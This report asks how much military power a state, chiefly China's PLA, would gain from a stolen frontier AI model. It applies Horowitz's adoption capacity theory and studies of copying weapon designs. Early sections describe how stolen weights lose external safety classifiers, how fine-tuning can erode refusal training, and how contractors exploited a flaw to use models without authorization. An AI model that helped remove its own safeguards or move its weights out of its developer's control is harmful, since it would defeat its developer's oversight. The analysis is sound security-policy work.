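# Military adoption capacity and the use of a stolen AI model

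## What is stolen when an AI model is stolen, and what is claimed about it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots and coding assistants is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A company sets the weights through training, in which it runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Anyone who copies the finished file and has enough suitable computer chips can run the model without the company's permission. Governments and AI companies therefore treat the theft of weights by a foreign state as a national security matter, and in the American debate that state is nearly always China.

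According to adoption capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in 2010, the money and organizational change that a military innovation demands determine which armed forces adopt it and which states gain power from it. Applied to a stolen model, the theory suggests that a rival could have the best AI system in the world and gain fairly little military power from it, because its armed forces lack the doctrine (settled ideas about how to fight), data or bureaucracy to use it. The best-documented test case is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

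### What the file holds and what it lacks

RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, describes weights as "the learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive data sets". When a user types a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed order, and turns the result back into words. Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, the holder changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, specialised set of data, which for an army might be its own manuals or intelligence reports.

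A thief with the file can do both. The Greek outlet Newsit explained in *OpenAI και Anthropic* that training the strongest models takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. A thief gets much of the capability without paying for its development, but still has to pay to run the model.

The thief also escapes the developer's control. Some safeguards are outside the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers, separate programs that screen the inputs and outputs of Claude models and block prohibited cyber activity. A stolen copy would come without them. Other safeguards, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, are in the weights, but fine-tuning can erode them. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when to publish a model, assumes that sophisticated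 adversaries can remove default safeguards.

The stolen file does not come with the chips needed to run the model. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) needs many chips, and even more if thousands of officers use it at once. The thief also does not get the engineers who built the model and know why it fails.

A thief who took only a model's weights would also lack the surrounding software, meaning the programs through which the model searches documents, runs code or hands work on to another system. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that in March 2026 Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. People who read that code got the tool without the model, the reverse of what a thief of weights would get.

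An American company also does not hold the PLA's sensor feeds, logistics records or target files, so the thief has to supply these itself, in whatever condition it keeps them. Lastly, the thief has the model only as it stood on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on training.

### Theft and the other ways to get a model

Most customers never receive a model's weights. They pay to send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, and the developer can monitor, limit or cut off this access. Even serious abuse of it is not weight theft. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems and had used models without authorization, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route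 stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. Once Anthropic closed it, the contractors could no longer use the models.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Suzanne Smalley notes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Someone who downloads such a model has the same kind of object as a thief and faces the same problems in using it. But companies choose which models to publish, and a thief would presumably go for the ones they keep back.

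Distillation, the route that people most often confuse with theft, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distiller never sees the stronger model's weights and ends up with a different set of weights, which approximates the stronger model in the areas the distiller asked about. Distillation can be done on a very large scale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly three million a day, that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba.

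A distilled model is usually a poorer copy than a stolen one, but a distiller can copy each new version for as long as it can get access. A thief has to repeat the theft to get a newer version. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It lists the models that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had drawn on since mid-2025, which range from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Fable 5 and span several generations of Anthropic's products.

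A theft adds more when the rival's other routes to a comparable model are poor. Commey gives each route (theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries, foreign releases, independent development) a constant chance per year of yielding an adequate substitute, and adds the rates for independent routes. In his baseline he assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year for a sophisticated adversary, which gives an expected wait of about 1.05 years. If theft contributed 0.2 a year to that total, perfect security at the laboratories would leave a rate of 0.75 and lengthen the expected wait to about 1.33 years, a delay of three to four months.

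### The public record on weight theft

As far as the public record shows, no government or company had confirmed by December 2026 that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The official accusations against China concern distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models through ordinary interfaces, shared subscriptions and resold accounts, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, likewise attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted" from American models. That report also has a classified annex.

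Known break-ins at AI companies also fall short of a state stealing a frontier model. Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual. In October 2026 hackers twice breached Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they reached some partially built models. That is closer to model theft, but neither this account nor Jonathan Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*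 (2026) mentions a frontier model or a state. Greig reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group for the first attack.

The record does suggest that a capable state might well succeed if it tried to steal a model's weights. RAND catalogued 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get them. For one of these, finding and exploiting a known type of flaw in the software that runs the model, its researchers put an amateur's chance of success below 20 percent and that of the best-resourced states above 80 percent. They also proposed five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, though Reuters could not verify this (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic calls its Mythos model "capable enough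 to be a target for well-resourced attackers" and has cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, said he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work there (NDTV, *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*). This is his belief, and even if he is right, it would not show that anyone has copied the weights.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, or may notice and keep quiet. OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI, and the story came out more than a year later through two anonymous sources. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee, wrote to five AI companies asking for data on every known attempt to access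 their weights. Alexandra Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story on the letters, that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors were known, so there may be some, but too few to study.

No known case shows how well an army does with a frontier model it has stolen. The evidence has to come from how armed forces adopted earlier innovations, what states gained from stolen weapon designs, and how the PLA uses models it obtained in other ways. Each comparison assumes that a stolen model would follow the same pattern, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

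### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that adoption limits the value of a stolen model can be set out like this:

1. The military value of an AI model depends on how well a military adopts it.
2. Adoption takes money and organizational change.
3. Theft supplies neither in full.
4. The rival is short of what theft does not supply.

Therefore the power that the rival gains from the theft is limited.

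The first two premises come from Horowitz. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compares AI to the internal combustion engine or electricity because it enables many things and is not itself a weapon. He illustrates the first premise with the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 and saw it as a way to carry spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. For the second premise, he considers unit costs, whether the technology is commercial or purely military, and how much adoption disrupts a force's main job or the standing of its elites.

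He cautions that he built the theory for major military innovations, meaning large changes in how a force fights and organizes itself. He thinks it needs adapting before it fits AI, which had produced no such innovation when he wrote. He also thinks AI may spread quickly among militaries if its military uses stay close to its commercial ones. This possibility weakens the argument, because a stolen chatbot model is a commercial technology, and an army could use it for paperwork and translation much as a company does. Targeting and battle management are less like commercial uses, so the point applies less to them.

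The third premise includes the words "in full" because theft does supply some of the money, by saving the thief a large sum in development costs. It might even supply a little of the organization, since a model that writes good software could do part of the work of connecting itself to an army's systems. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, built for single tasks, for which this was hardly a possibility.

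The fourth premise is the only one about a particular country at a particular time. It could be true of the PLA this year but not in five years, or of one branch but not another. The conclusion does not follow without it, because a rival with plenty of money and a flexible military would get the full benefit of what it stole.

### A strong version and a weak one

"Limited" can mean two things. In the strong version, organization is the binding constraint, so a better model adds nothing until the rival is better organized. In the weak version, a badly organized force still gains something from the model, but less than a well-organized force would.

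An example with invented numbers shows how much the strong and weak versions differ. Suppose we score a military's access to AI models and its organization from 0 to 10 each. In the strong version, power is the smaller of the two scores, so power = min(access, organization). In the weak version, we multiply the scores and divide by 10 to keep the result on the same scale, so power = access × organization ÷ 10. In every case below, a theft raises access to 9.

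| Invented case | Access before theft | Organization | Minimum: before → after | Product: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good models already, poor organization | 4 | 3 | 3 → 3 (no gain) | 1.2 → 2.7 (gain 1.5) |
| Good models already, strong organization | 4 | 8 | 4 → 8 (gain 4) | 3.2 → 7.2 (gain 4) |
| Weak models, poor organization | 2 | 3 | 2 → 3 (gain 1) | 0.6 → 2.7 (gain 2.1) |

The two functions give the same gain for a well-organized force, so the choice between them matters only when organization is poor. In the first row, the poorly organized force gains nothing from the theft under the strong version but more than doubles its power under the weak version. Even then, it remains far behind a well-organized force with the same model, at 2.7 against 7.2. These figures don't determine whether a defender should be reassured by that gap or worried by the doubling.

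The third row shows that the strong version depends on an unstated assumption. Even when we take the minimum of access and organization, a theft is worthless only if the rival's existing access already matches or exceeds its organization, and that depends on the other routes to access. If Chinese laboratories have near-frontier models of their own, through distillation or honest work, the first row is the better picture and the strong version may hold. If they do not, even a poorly organized PLA gains from the theft, until its organization becomes the limit.

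Commey's rule about time is similar to the minimum rule. If the prerequisites on a route to a capability can be completed in parallel, the user is ready only when the slowest is complete. If they must be completed in sequence, their durations add. A state that copies the weights in January and finishes a secure data network for them in December has a usable system in December. The time between the two dates is the adoption lag, during which the developer trains newer models.

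Time also weakens the strong version because a stolen model that adds nothing when it arrives can help later, if the force reforms before the copy is out of date. Suppose the force in the first row reforms and its organization rises from 3 to 6. Without the theft, the minimum function would hold it at 4, the level of its own models, but with the theft it would reach 6.

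## Adoption capacity theory and its tests

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) asks why some new ways of fighting spread quickly between armed forces while others hardly spread at all, a more general question than the use of stolen software. He argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organizational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. Horowitz limits his theory to states' ability to adopt a technology and does not try to explain why one government wants a weapon and another doesn't, an omission his critics have emphasized.

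### What counts as a major military innovation

Horowitz limits the theory to major military innovations. In his full definition, the change in warfare must also be "relevant to leading military organizations" and intended to turn resources into power more efficiently. A new gun or aircraft does not qualify by itself, because the innovation includes people, training and plans. A state can therefore own the equipment without having adopted the innovation. Chavez, reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes Horowitz's description of these innovations as "systems for applying military force, not just individual technologies".

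Each innovation has a demonstration point, when the first state to use it reveals roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima. According to *Book Review*, a critical essay on the book, Horowitz distinguishes between internal and external responses by other states. Internally, a state can try to adopt the innovation or to counter it. Externally, it can ally against the innovator, side with it (bandwagoning) or stay neutral. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt first, most states follow, and some adopt late.

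### How Horowitz measures money and organization

Financial intensity means the resources a state must mobilize to adopt the innovation. The largest part is usually the cost of each unit of hardware. Civilian uses reduce the resources a state needs, because private companies then pay for much of the technology's development and spread it themselves. Horowitz's example is the railway. Commercial demand for fast freight led to dense networks around the world in the nineteenth century, and no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. Stealth technology has no such market, and other states have found it unusually hard to copy.

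Organizational capital is harder to measure. Horowitz borrows the idea from the study of companies, where an analyst can estimate it by subtracting the value of a firm's physical assets from its stock-market value. He describes an army's organizational capital as the non-technological side of generating force, meaning doctrine, education and training. Because an army has no stock-market value, he estimates its organizational capital through three indirect measures.

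One is the critical task, which is what the organization believes its main job to be. A force with a broad idea of its job can change its methods more easily than one that has come to treat a particular method as the job. Horowitz's article *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, also from 2010, gives the American army in Vietnam as an example of a force with a narrow idea of its job. The army saw its job as applying overwhelming firepower, ran search-and-destroy missions, judged success by counting enemy bodies, and found it hard to take up counterinsurgency. Horowitz classifies forces by reading their internal documents.

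Another measure is spending on experimentation, which he draws from budget figures. A force that already pays people to try unfamiliar methods should find it easier to adopt a new one.

The last is organizational age. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Horowitz expects older organizations to be more rigid, because over time more offices gain the power to block decisions and more people build careers on existing methods. He measures the age of a state's armed forces from the last regime change or defeat in a major war, assuming that such a shock clears away the old arrangements.

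The age rule gives odd results for this report's main case because they depend on whether China's short but bloody border war with Vietnam in 1979 counts as a major defeat. If it does, the PLA was 47 years old in 2026. If it doesn't, and the count starts with the Communist victory of 1949, the PLA was 77. The American forces were 51, if counted from the fall of Saigon in 1975. So by this rule the PLA is either slightly less rigid than the American forces or much more rigid.

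Horowitz also infers how much organizational capital an innovation requires from the first mover. If the force that introduced the innovation was young, open-minded about its task and willing to experiment, he concludes that imitators will have to be much the same. A state succeeds if its money and organizational capital both exceed what the innovation requires.

That condition is a pair of thresholds. As with the minimum function in the previous section, extra money does not make up for missing organizational capital. The theory in its original form therefore fits the strong version of the argument about stolen models, in which a badly organized force gains nothing. But this is partly because Horowitz records only whether a state adopted, so his cases cannot show whether half-adoption yields half the power.

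### What the theory predicts

Horowitz expects an innovation to spread more slowly, and fewer states to try to adopt it, the more money or organizational change it requires. He expects states that judge they cannot adopt it to look for another response, such as an alliance or a cheap countermeasure.

He also predicts that expensive innovations favour states that are already rich and strong, while cheap ones threaten them. He expects innovations that demand a lot of reorganization to give the first mover a longer lead, because rivals need longer to reorganize. These innovations also make changes in the ranking of powers more likely, since the strongest military may be unable to reorganize. If an innovation spreads slowly, its owner may win wars quickly against opponents who lack it, but if it spreads fast, both sides have it and the fighting is likely to be more intense.

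Horowitz tests all this on four cases, chosen to differ as much as possible in cost and in organizational change.

| | Large organizational change | Small organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Carrier warfare: very few adopters and a long lead for the first movers | Nuclear weapons: rich states first, others as the cost falls |
| Low cost | Suicide bombing: new groups adopt, established ones mostly do not | None of the four cases |

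The fourth case is the battlefleet of big-gun battleships at the start of the twentieth century. Horowitz rates it medium on both counts.

Stealing a model saves the development costs, which moves the thief from the table's upper row towards the lower one, but it does not change the column. Some uses of the model require little reorganization and fall in the empty cell, where Horowitz would expect rapid spread. Uses that require a great deal of reorganization fall in the same cell as suicide bombing, and critics have attacked the evidence for that cell more heavily than any other part of the theory.

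### Carrier warfare

The Royal Navy was better than any other navy at fighting with battleships, so its officers saw carriers as spotters, with planes that would find the enemy fleet and help the battleships aim. Seeing the carrier as a floating airfield, whose planes would strike the enemy themselves, required officers to accept that the battleship might no longer be the centre of the fleet. Admirals who had risen by commanding battleships ran most of the world's navies, and few were eager to accept that.

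The American and Japanese navies, rising powers with less invested in the battleship, worked out the other use of the carrier. Britain had the technology before either of them and could easily pay for it, but the Royal Navy saw its critical task as winning battles between lines of battleships and fitted the carrier into that task. This is the best evidence in Horowitz's book for the first premise of the argument about stolen models, that the military value of a technology depends on how a force adopts it.

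After the Second World War every navy knew what carriers were for, but most could not use them that way. A carrier crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the ships, submarines and planes around it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 Horowitz thought China's navy was only beginning to be competent at it after two decades of work. Most other states gave up on competing at sea, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers. Countermeasures like these may let a rival that cannot use a technology well make it less useful to others.

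The carrier case has two weaknesses. Carriers are extremely expensive as well as hard to operate, so when a middling power does without them, we cannot tell whether it lacked the money or the organization. The British and Soviet examples are more informative because both states could pay. The other weakness is Horowitz's standard for success. According to *Book Review*, he counts a navy as an adopter only if it has something like a full American carrier group, with a supercarrier and its escorts. France, which operates the *Charles de Gaulle*, fails that test, though it would come close to passing on a graded scale. Such a scale would suit the weak version of the argument better, since France plainly gets some power out of its carrier.

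### Nuclear weapons and the battlefleet

Nuclear weapons cost an enormous amount to develop, but a state does not have to rebuild its armed forces to benefit from them, and even a crude bomb is very powerful. Horowitz therefore treats financial cost as the main barrier to adopting them. Many states that could have built a bomb chose American protection instead and accepted alliance obligations in return. He expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. A state can also spread its investment over many years and still have a bomb at the end, whereas a half-finished carrier force is of little use.

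*Book Review* points to two countries that fit the theory badly. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea dropped its nuclear effort once the United States extended its nuclear protection. Horowitz can answer the North Korean example by pointing to the falling cost of nuclear weapons. The South Korean example is harder for him to answer because the country's need for a bomb changed, not its ability to make one.

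Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to any general claim that armies gain little from a technology until they reorganize. How much they need to reorganize depends on the technology. If some military use of AI also required little reorganization, and worked well enough when a small separate unit ran it, a badly organized army could benefit from stealing a model.

The battlefleet is the case in which a newcomer benefited. Horowitz separates the fleet of large battleships, which Britain's *Dreadnought* transformed, from the flotilla of torpedo boats and submarines that smaller navies could afford. *Dreadnought* was so much better than earlier battleships that navies without such ships fell behind. That should have helped Britain, which built it first. But Britain also had the most older ships, while Germany did not have to convert or abandon an out-of-date fleet. Germany was inferior at first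 but then gained on Britain. A less experienced force is therefore not always worse at adopting an innovation, because it may have less to give up.

### The dispute over suicide bombing

Horowitz cites an estimate that the materials for a suicide bomb cost about $150, but he argues that the method is hard for an established group to adopt, for organizational reasons. The group has to recruit and train differently, because a bomber does not need to learn how to escape or withstand interrogation. It also loses members, perhaps skilled ones, with every attack. The Provisional IRA, which judged its operations partly by whether its volunteers survived, never adopted the method. Al-Qaeda did, but despite having money, recruits and weapons, it sent members to learn from Hezbollah before the embassy bombings of 1998.

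To test this explanation, Horowitz began with a database of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. By July 2006, 41 of them had adopted suicide bombing. His main measure of organizational capital was age, defined as 2006 minus the year in which the group was founded. He then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome vary with other factors. In the simplest version, with age as the only factor, his estimates give

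probability of adoption = 1 / (1 + e^(0.407 + 0.066 × age)).

Each extra year of age lowers the odds of adoption by about 6 percent. The formula gives Hamas, founded in 1988, a 17 percent probability of adoption at age 18. It gives the Provisional IRA a probability of about 5 percent at age 37.

The effect held when Horowitz added each group's motivation, region and links to al-Qaeda. But when he allowed it to differ between religious and non-religious groups, it held only for the religious ones. A religious group had a 50 to 60 percent chance of being an adopter in its first five years, which fell to 15 percent by year 22. Among non-religious groups, the chance was below 8 percent even in the early years, and its decline with age was too slight to be statistically significant. Horowitz explains that networks of religious groups passed practical know-how from one group to another, so capacity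 mattered only where groups had something to learn from.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it no longer supported the theory once they had corrected the research design. Horowitz published a reply, which they quoted at length and answered in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They had three main objections.

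The Gillis thought that Horowitz's age variable recorded when a group was founded, not how long it had existed. A group founded in 1983 gets an age of 23 whether it lasted one year or 23, while a group founded in 2005 that lasted one year gets an age of 1. The two groups that lasted one year had equally little time to become bureaucratic, yet their recorded ages differ by 22 years. The Gillis also thought that size would measure rigidity better than age, because the management research Horowitz drew on is largely about big firms. When they sorted the groups into four size bands, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely, whereas the theory implies that it should make adoption less likely.

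Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Horowitz interprets this as a sign that young groups are flexible. Gilli and Gilli reply that the attacks and the war that followed may have produced groups that intended to use suicide bombing from the start, in which case their youth would not explain why they adopted it.

Their last objection is to Horowitz's assumption that every terrorist group has an interest in a deadlier tactic because every group faces the threat of extinction. On that assumption, a group that did not adopt the tactic must have been unable to. The Gillis see no reason to believe that all 233 groups wanted to adopt it. As a stand-in for how much a group had to gain, they used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army it was fighting, on the theory that suicide attacks are a way of reaching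 well-protected targets. With that variable included, the effect of age was not significant at the conventional 5 percent level in 7 of their 9 models. An effect is significant at that level only if results at least as strong would occur by chance alone less than one time in twenty.

Horowitz answered that the theory's main prediction does concern founding dates, and that groups formed before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s should be less likely to adopt it than groups formed afterwards. He tried another measure of age, took account of when each group was last active, and dropped groups that had ended before 1987. He also argued that the Gillis' size bands were too broad, since they put groups of 100 and 1,000 members together, and that their data on armoured vehicles stopped in 2001, just before suicide bombing became common. He added that bombers mostly attack fixed targets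 such as police stations and bases, which tanks do little to protect.

The Gillis have the stronger argument about age. If the date of founding matters, exposure could explain the pattern just as well as flexibility could. A group that operated between 1987 and 1997 saw the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas and could imitate them, while a group that closed down in 1987 had seen very little. Horowitz's new tests do not separate these explanations or show whether the groups formed after 2001 were flexible or simply willing.

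Their own alternative is less secure. They admit that the count of armoured vehicles is a rough guide to how well an enemy protects its buildings. The result for age misses the 5 percent level, but this does not show that age has no effect, because a real effect could easily go undetected with only 41 adopters. Their evidence on targets is stronger. By their count, 76.7 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which suggests that many groups chose the tactic for the targets it could reach.

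Later research has not settled the matter. Goldenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Industrialized Martyrdom* (2023), covers 140 groups between 1998 and 2012. Older groups, and groups that took up suicide attacks late in their existence, carried out fewer of them, as Horowitz would expect. Groups that faced larger state militaries carried out more, which fits the Gillis' argument about incentives. But Goldenberg mainly counted attacks, and a group's reasons for using a tactic may often differ from its reasons for adopting it. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (Braun and Genkin, 2014) argues that collectivist cultures make the tactic more acceptable and that accounts based on organizational capacity leave part of the pattern unexplained.

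### What survives for states

The Gillis still say that organization affects the spread of military innovations in general, and they had found in their own research that it constrains the spread of drone warfare. They praise Horowitz's work on battleships, carriers and nuclear weapons, but argue that the suicide bombing data cannot support the statistical conclusion he draws from them.

The objection about motive is also weaker for the state cases, because historians can see what governments tried to do. The Soviet Union spent decades on carriers and Britain invented them, so neither lacked interest. Both could afford carriers but got less from them than others did. This is reasonable support for the claim that organization can limit what a military gets out of a technology it already has.

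The theory does not supply a reliable way to measure organizational capital in advance. According to *Book Review*, Horowitz never defines the term precisely, and his three measures leave out things as basic as the education of the personnel. Age, one of the three, may even indicate the opposite of what he assumes, since an old organization may have survived because it adapts well. Vague measures also make it easy to infer from a state's success that it had the capacity. To avoid this, Horowitz insists on measuring capacity in the period just before an innovation appears, but his evidence on critical task and experimentation is a matter of judgement, and he has only three cases on states.

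These problems also apply to a stolen model. Suppose the PLA obtained an American model and, two years later, was still not using it to choose targets. Its bureaucracy might have blocked the project, its commanders might have distrusted a foreign model that could contain hidden flaws, or they might have had a Chinese model that was good enough. Only the first would be a failure of adoption capacity. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need evidence that the PLA had tried to use the model, as the Soviet navy tried to use carriers, and evidence about the PLA's organization from before the theft.

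### Applying the theory to artificial intelligence

Horowitz returned to the theory eight years later in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), but he thought AI was too new for the theory to be applied without adapting it first. In his view, AI had not even reached the stage of the tank's first appearance in the First World War, and was still further from the German combination of tanks, aircraft and radio in the Second.

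Horowitz's adaptation replaces the measurements with three questions: how the technology might change the character of war, how different militaries might use it or fail to for bureaucratic reasons, and how it will spread. The answers depend on the application. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't change an air force's structure or its most prestigious jobs, whereas software that coordinates a battle would require new specialists, new promotion rules and perhaps a different mix of weapons. A current frontier model can translate, write code and summarize intelligence with the same weights, which makes it much broader than the single-purpose systems he discusses, so the theory has to be applied to each use separately.

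Horowitz describes two possible futures for the spread of military AI. In the dual-use one, armies rely on much the same AI as companies do, so it spreads quickly and the first mover's advantage is short. Militaries end up with systems of about the same quality and may compete on numbers instead. They differ in how well they design their forces, training and plans around the technology. His example is the Battle of France in 1940, when the Germans, French and British all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and the Germans won with a new way of combining them.

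In the military-only future, the most important applications have no civilian counterpart, the main example being battle management at machine speed. Even when a civilian equivalent exists, as with image recognition, the military version needs protection against hacking, jamming and attempts to fool it. Such systems depend partly on classified knowledge and are difficult to connect to a force's other systems. Rivals would therefore find them hard to copy, and the state that developed them first could keep its lead for longer.

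Horowitz mentions espionage in discussing cost and secrecy. If the computing power needed to develop advanced algorithms stays beyond companies in most countries, he expects AI to spread only by deliberate routes, such as trade, agreements between governments, or hacking. That would slow the spread and help the innovators. Where a technology has only military uses, a rival must either imitate what it can observe or steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Horowitz notes that a trained algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to train. He does not discuss what happens in the thief's armed forces after the theft.

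A stolen frontier model doesn't fit neatly into either future. It is a commercial product, so it resembles the dual-use case, but it is scarce because few companies can afford to train one. The file lacks the military-only part, which consists of the connections to an armed force's sensors and weapons, the protection against deception, and the additional training on secret data. A thief therefore gets sooner the part that Horowitz expects to spread easily anyway, and still has to produce the part that he expects to be hard to copy.

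The theory does not imply that the thief will be a worse adopter than its victim. Horowitz thinks the risk of failing to adapt is traditionally highest for the world's leading military, which sees little reason to change while it believes it is ahead. He considers whether China might develop battle-management algorithms faster than the United States, or be more willing to use them, which could shift power in the Asia-Pacific. He cites the Royal Navy and its aircraft carriers as a precedent for the United States.

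## Copying a weapon design and copying a working model

Horowitz mostly studies what armed forces do with a technology once they can get it. Other scholars have studied an earlier step, in which a state steals a weapon design and tries to build the weapon. They often find that the state builds it slowly and badly. These findings are a weaker reason to expect little from a stolen AI model, because the thief already has the finished model and doesn't have to build it from a design.

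Building a weapon from a copied design is difficult because it requires absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) defines absorptive capacity as a country's ability to recognize, take in and use knowledge from outside. In weapons production, it consists of laboratories, test sites, machine tools, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down, often because they could not put it into words. For example, an experienced engineer may see that one version of a part will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to say why.

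Engineers and factories need both of these to make a weapon, while an armed force needs organizational capital to use it. A country can be strong at making weapons and weak at using them, or the reverse. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35 fighters from Russia, an upgraded version of a plane that Chinese factories had spent years trying to copy. The purchase gave the air force a working aircraft but did not solve the factories' problem.

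### Why a stolen blueprint is not enough

Andrea and Mauro Gilli have made the fullest case that stealing weapon designs brings little benefit. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they reject the common view that a rising state can let its rivals pay for research and then cheaply copy the results. They argue that copying saves time and money only if the imitator can develop the necessary industry fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. They think both conditions held around 1900 but that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

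A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. With 300 parts there are 44,850 pairs, and with 300,000 parts there are about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the problem. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million.

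The Gillis also argue that the skills and machines for making weapons have become more specialized. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers used the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today, converting car factories does little to help a country make advanced weapons. On the F-117 stealth aircraft, three screw heads protruding by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to make the plane visible to radar. Soviet spies obtained information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to produce them.

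Documents also leave out much of what the makers know. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to reproduce a material codenamed Fogbank for its own nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and nearly all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. Hiring or kidnapping an engineer helps less than it once did, because over 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 and each knew only a fraction of it. Mauro Gilli told the magazine The Diplomat that stolen designs may also be out of date or contain instructions that an outsider cannot follow.

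### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

The Gillis test the argument on two rising powers. When Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had resisted bigger and costlier ships and held back German research on turbines. Yet German yards matched the British design within three to five years. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as strong as the eight-inch British plate, and the chemical industry supplied better propellant. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit.

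China had far more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. According to the Gillis, Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, recruited people who had worked for Western aerospace firms, and spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Even so, the J-20 entered service in 2017 with weak engines and with small forward wings that make it easier to see on radar. A more advanced engine exploded in a ground test in 2015. Even the Chinese copy of the older Su-27, which Russia had helped China assemble, reportedly needed an engine overhaul every 30 flying hours at one point, compared with every 400 for the original.

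The evidence that China struggled is good, at least up to early 2019, where it ends, but the evidence that theft helped it little is weaker. The J-20 took about twenty years from the start of the project to entering service, as did the F-22, the American fighter it most resembles. China, however, began with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so without foreign help it might have needed thirty years or failed altogether. The Gillis also estimate that a J-20 costs 14 to 20 percent less than an F-22, but their prices, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. The price of one more aircraft is also a poor measure of what theft saves, which is mostly the cost of development.

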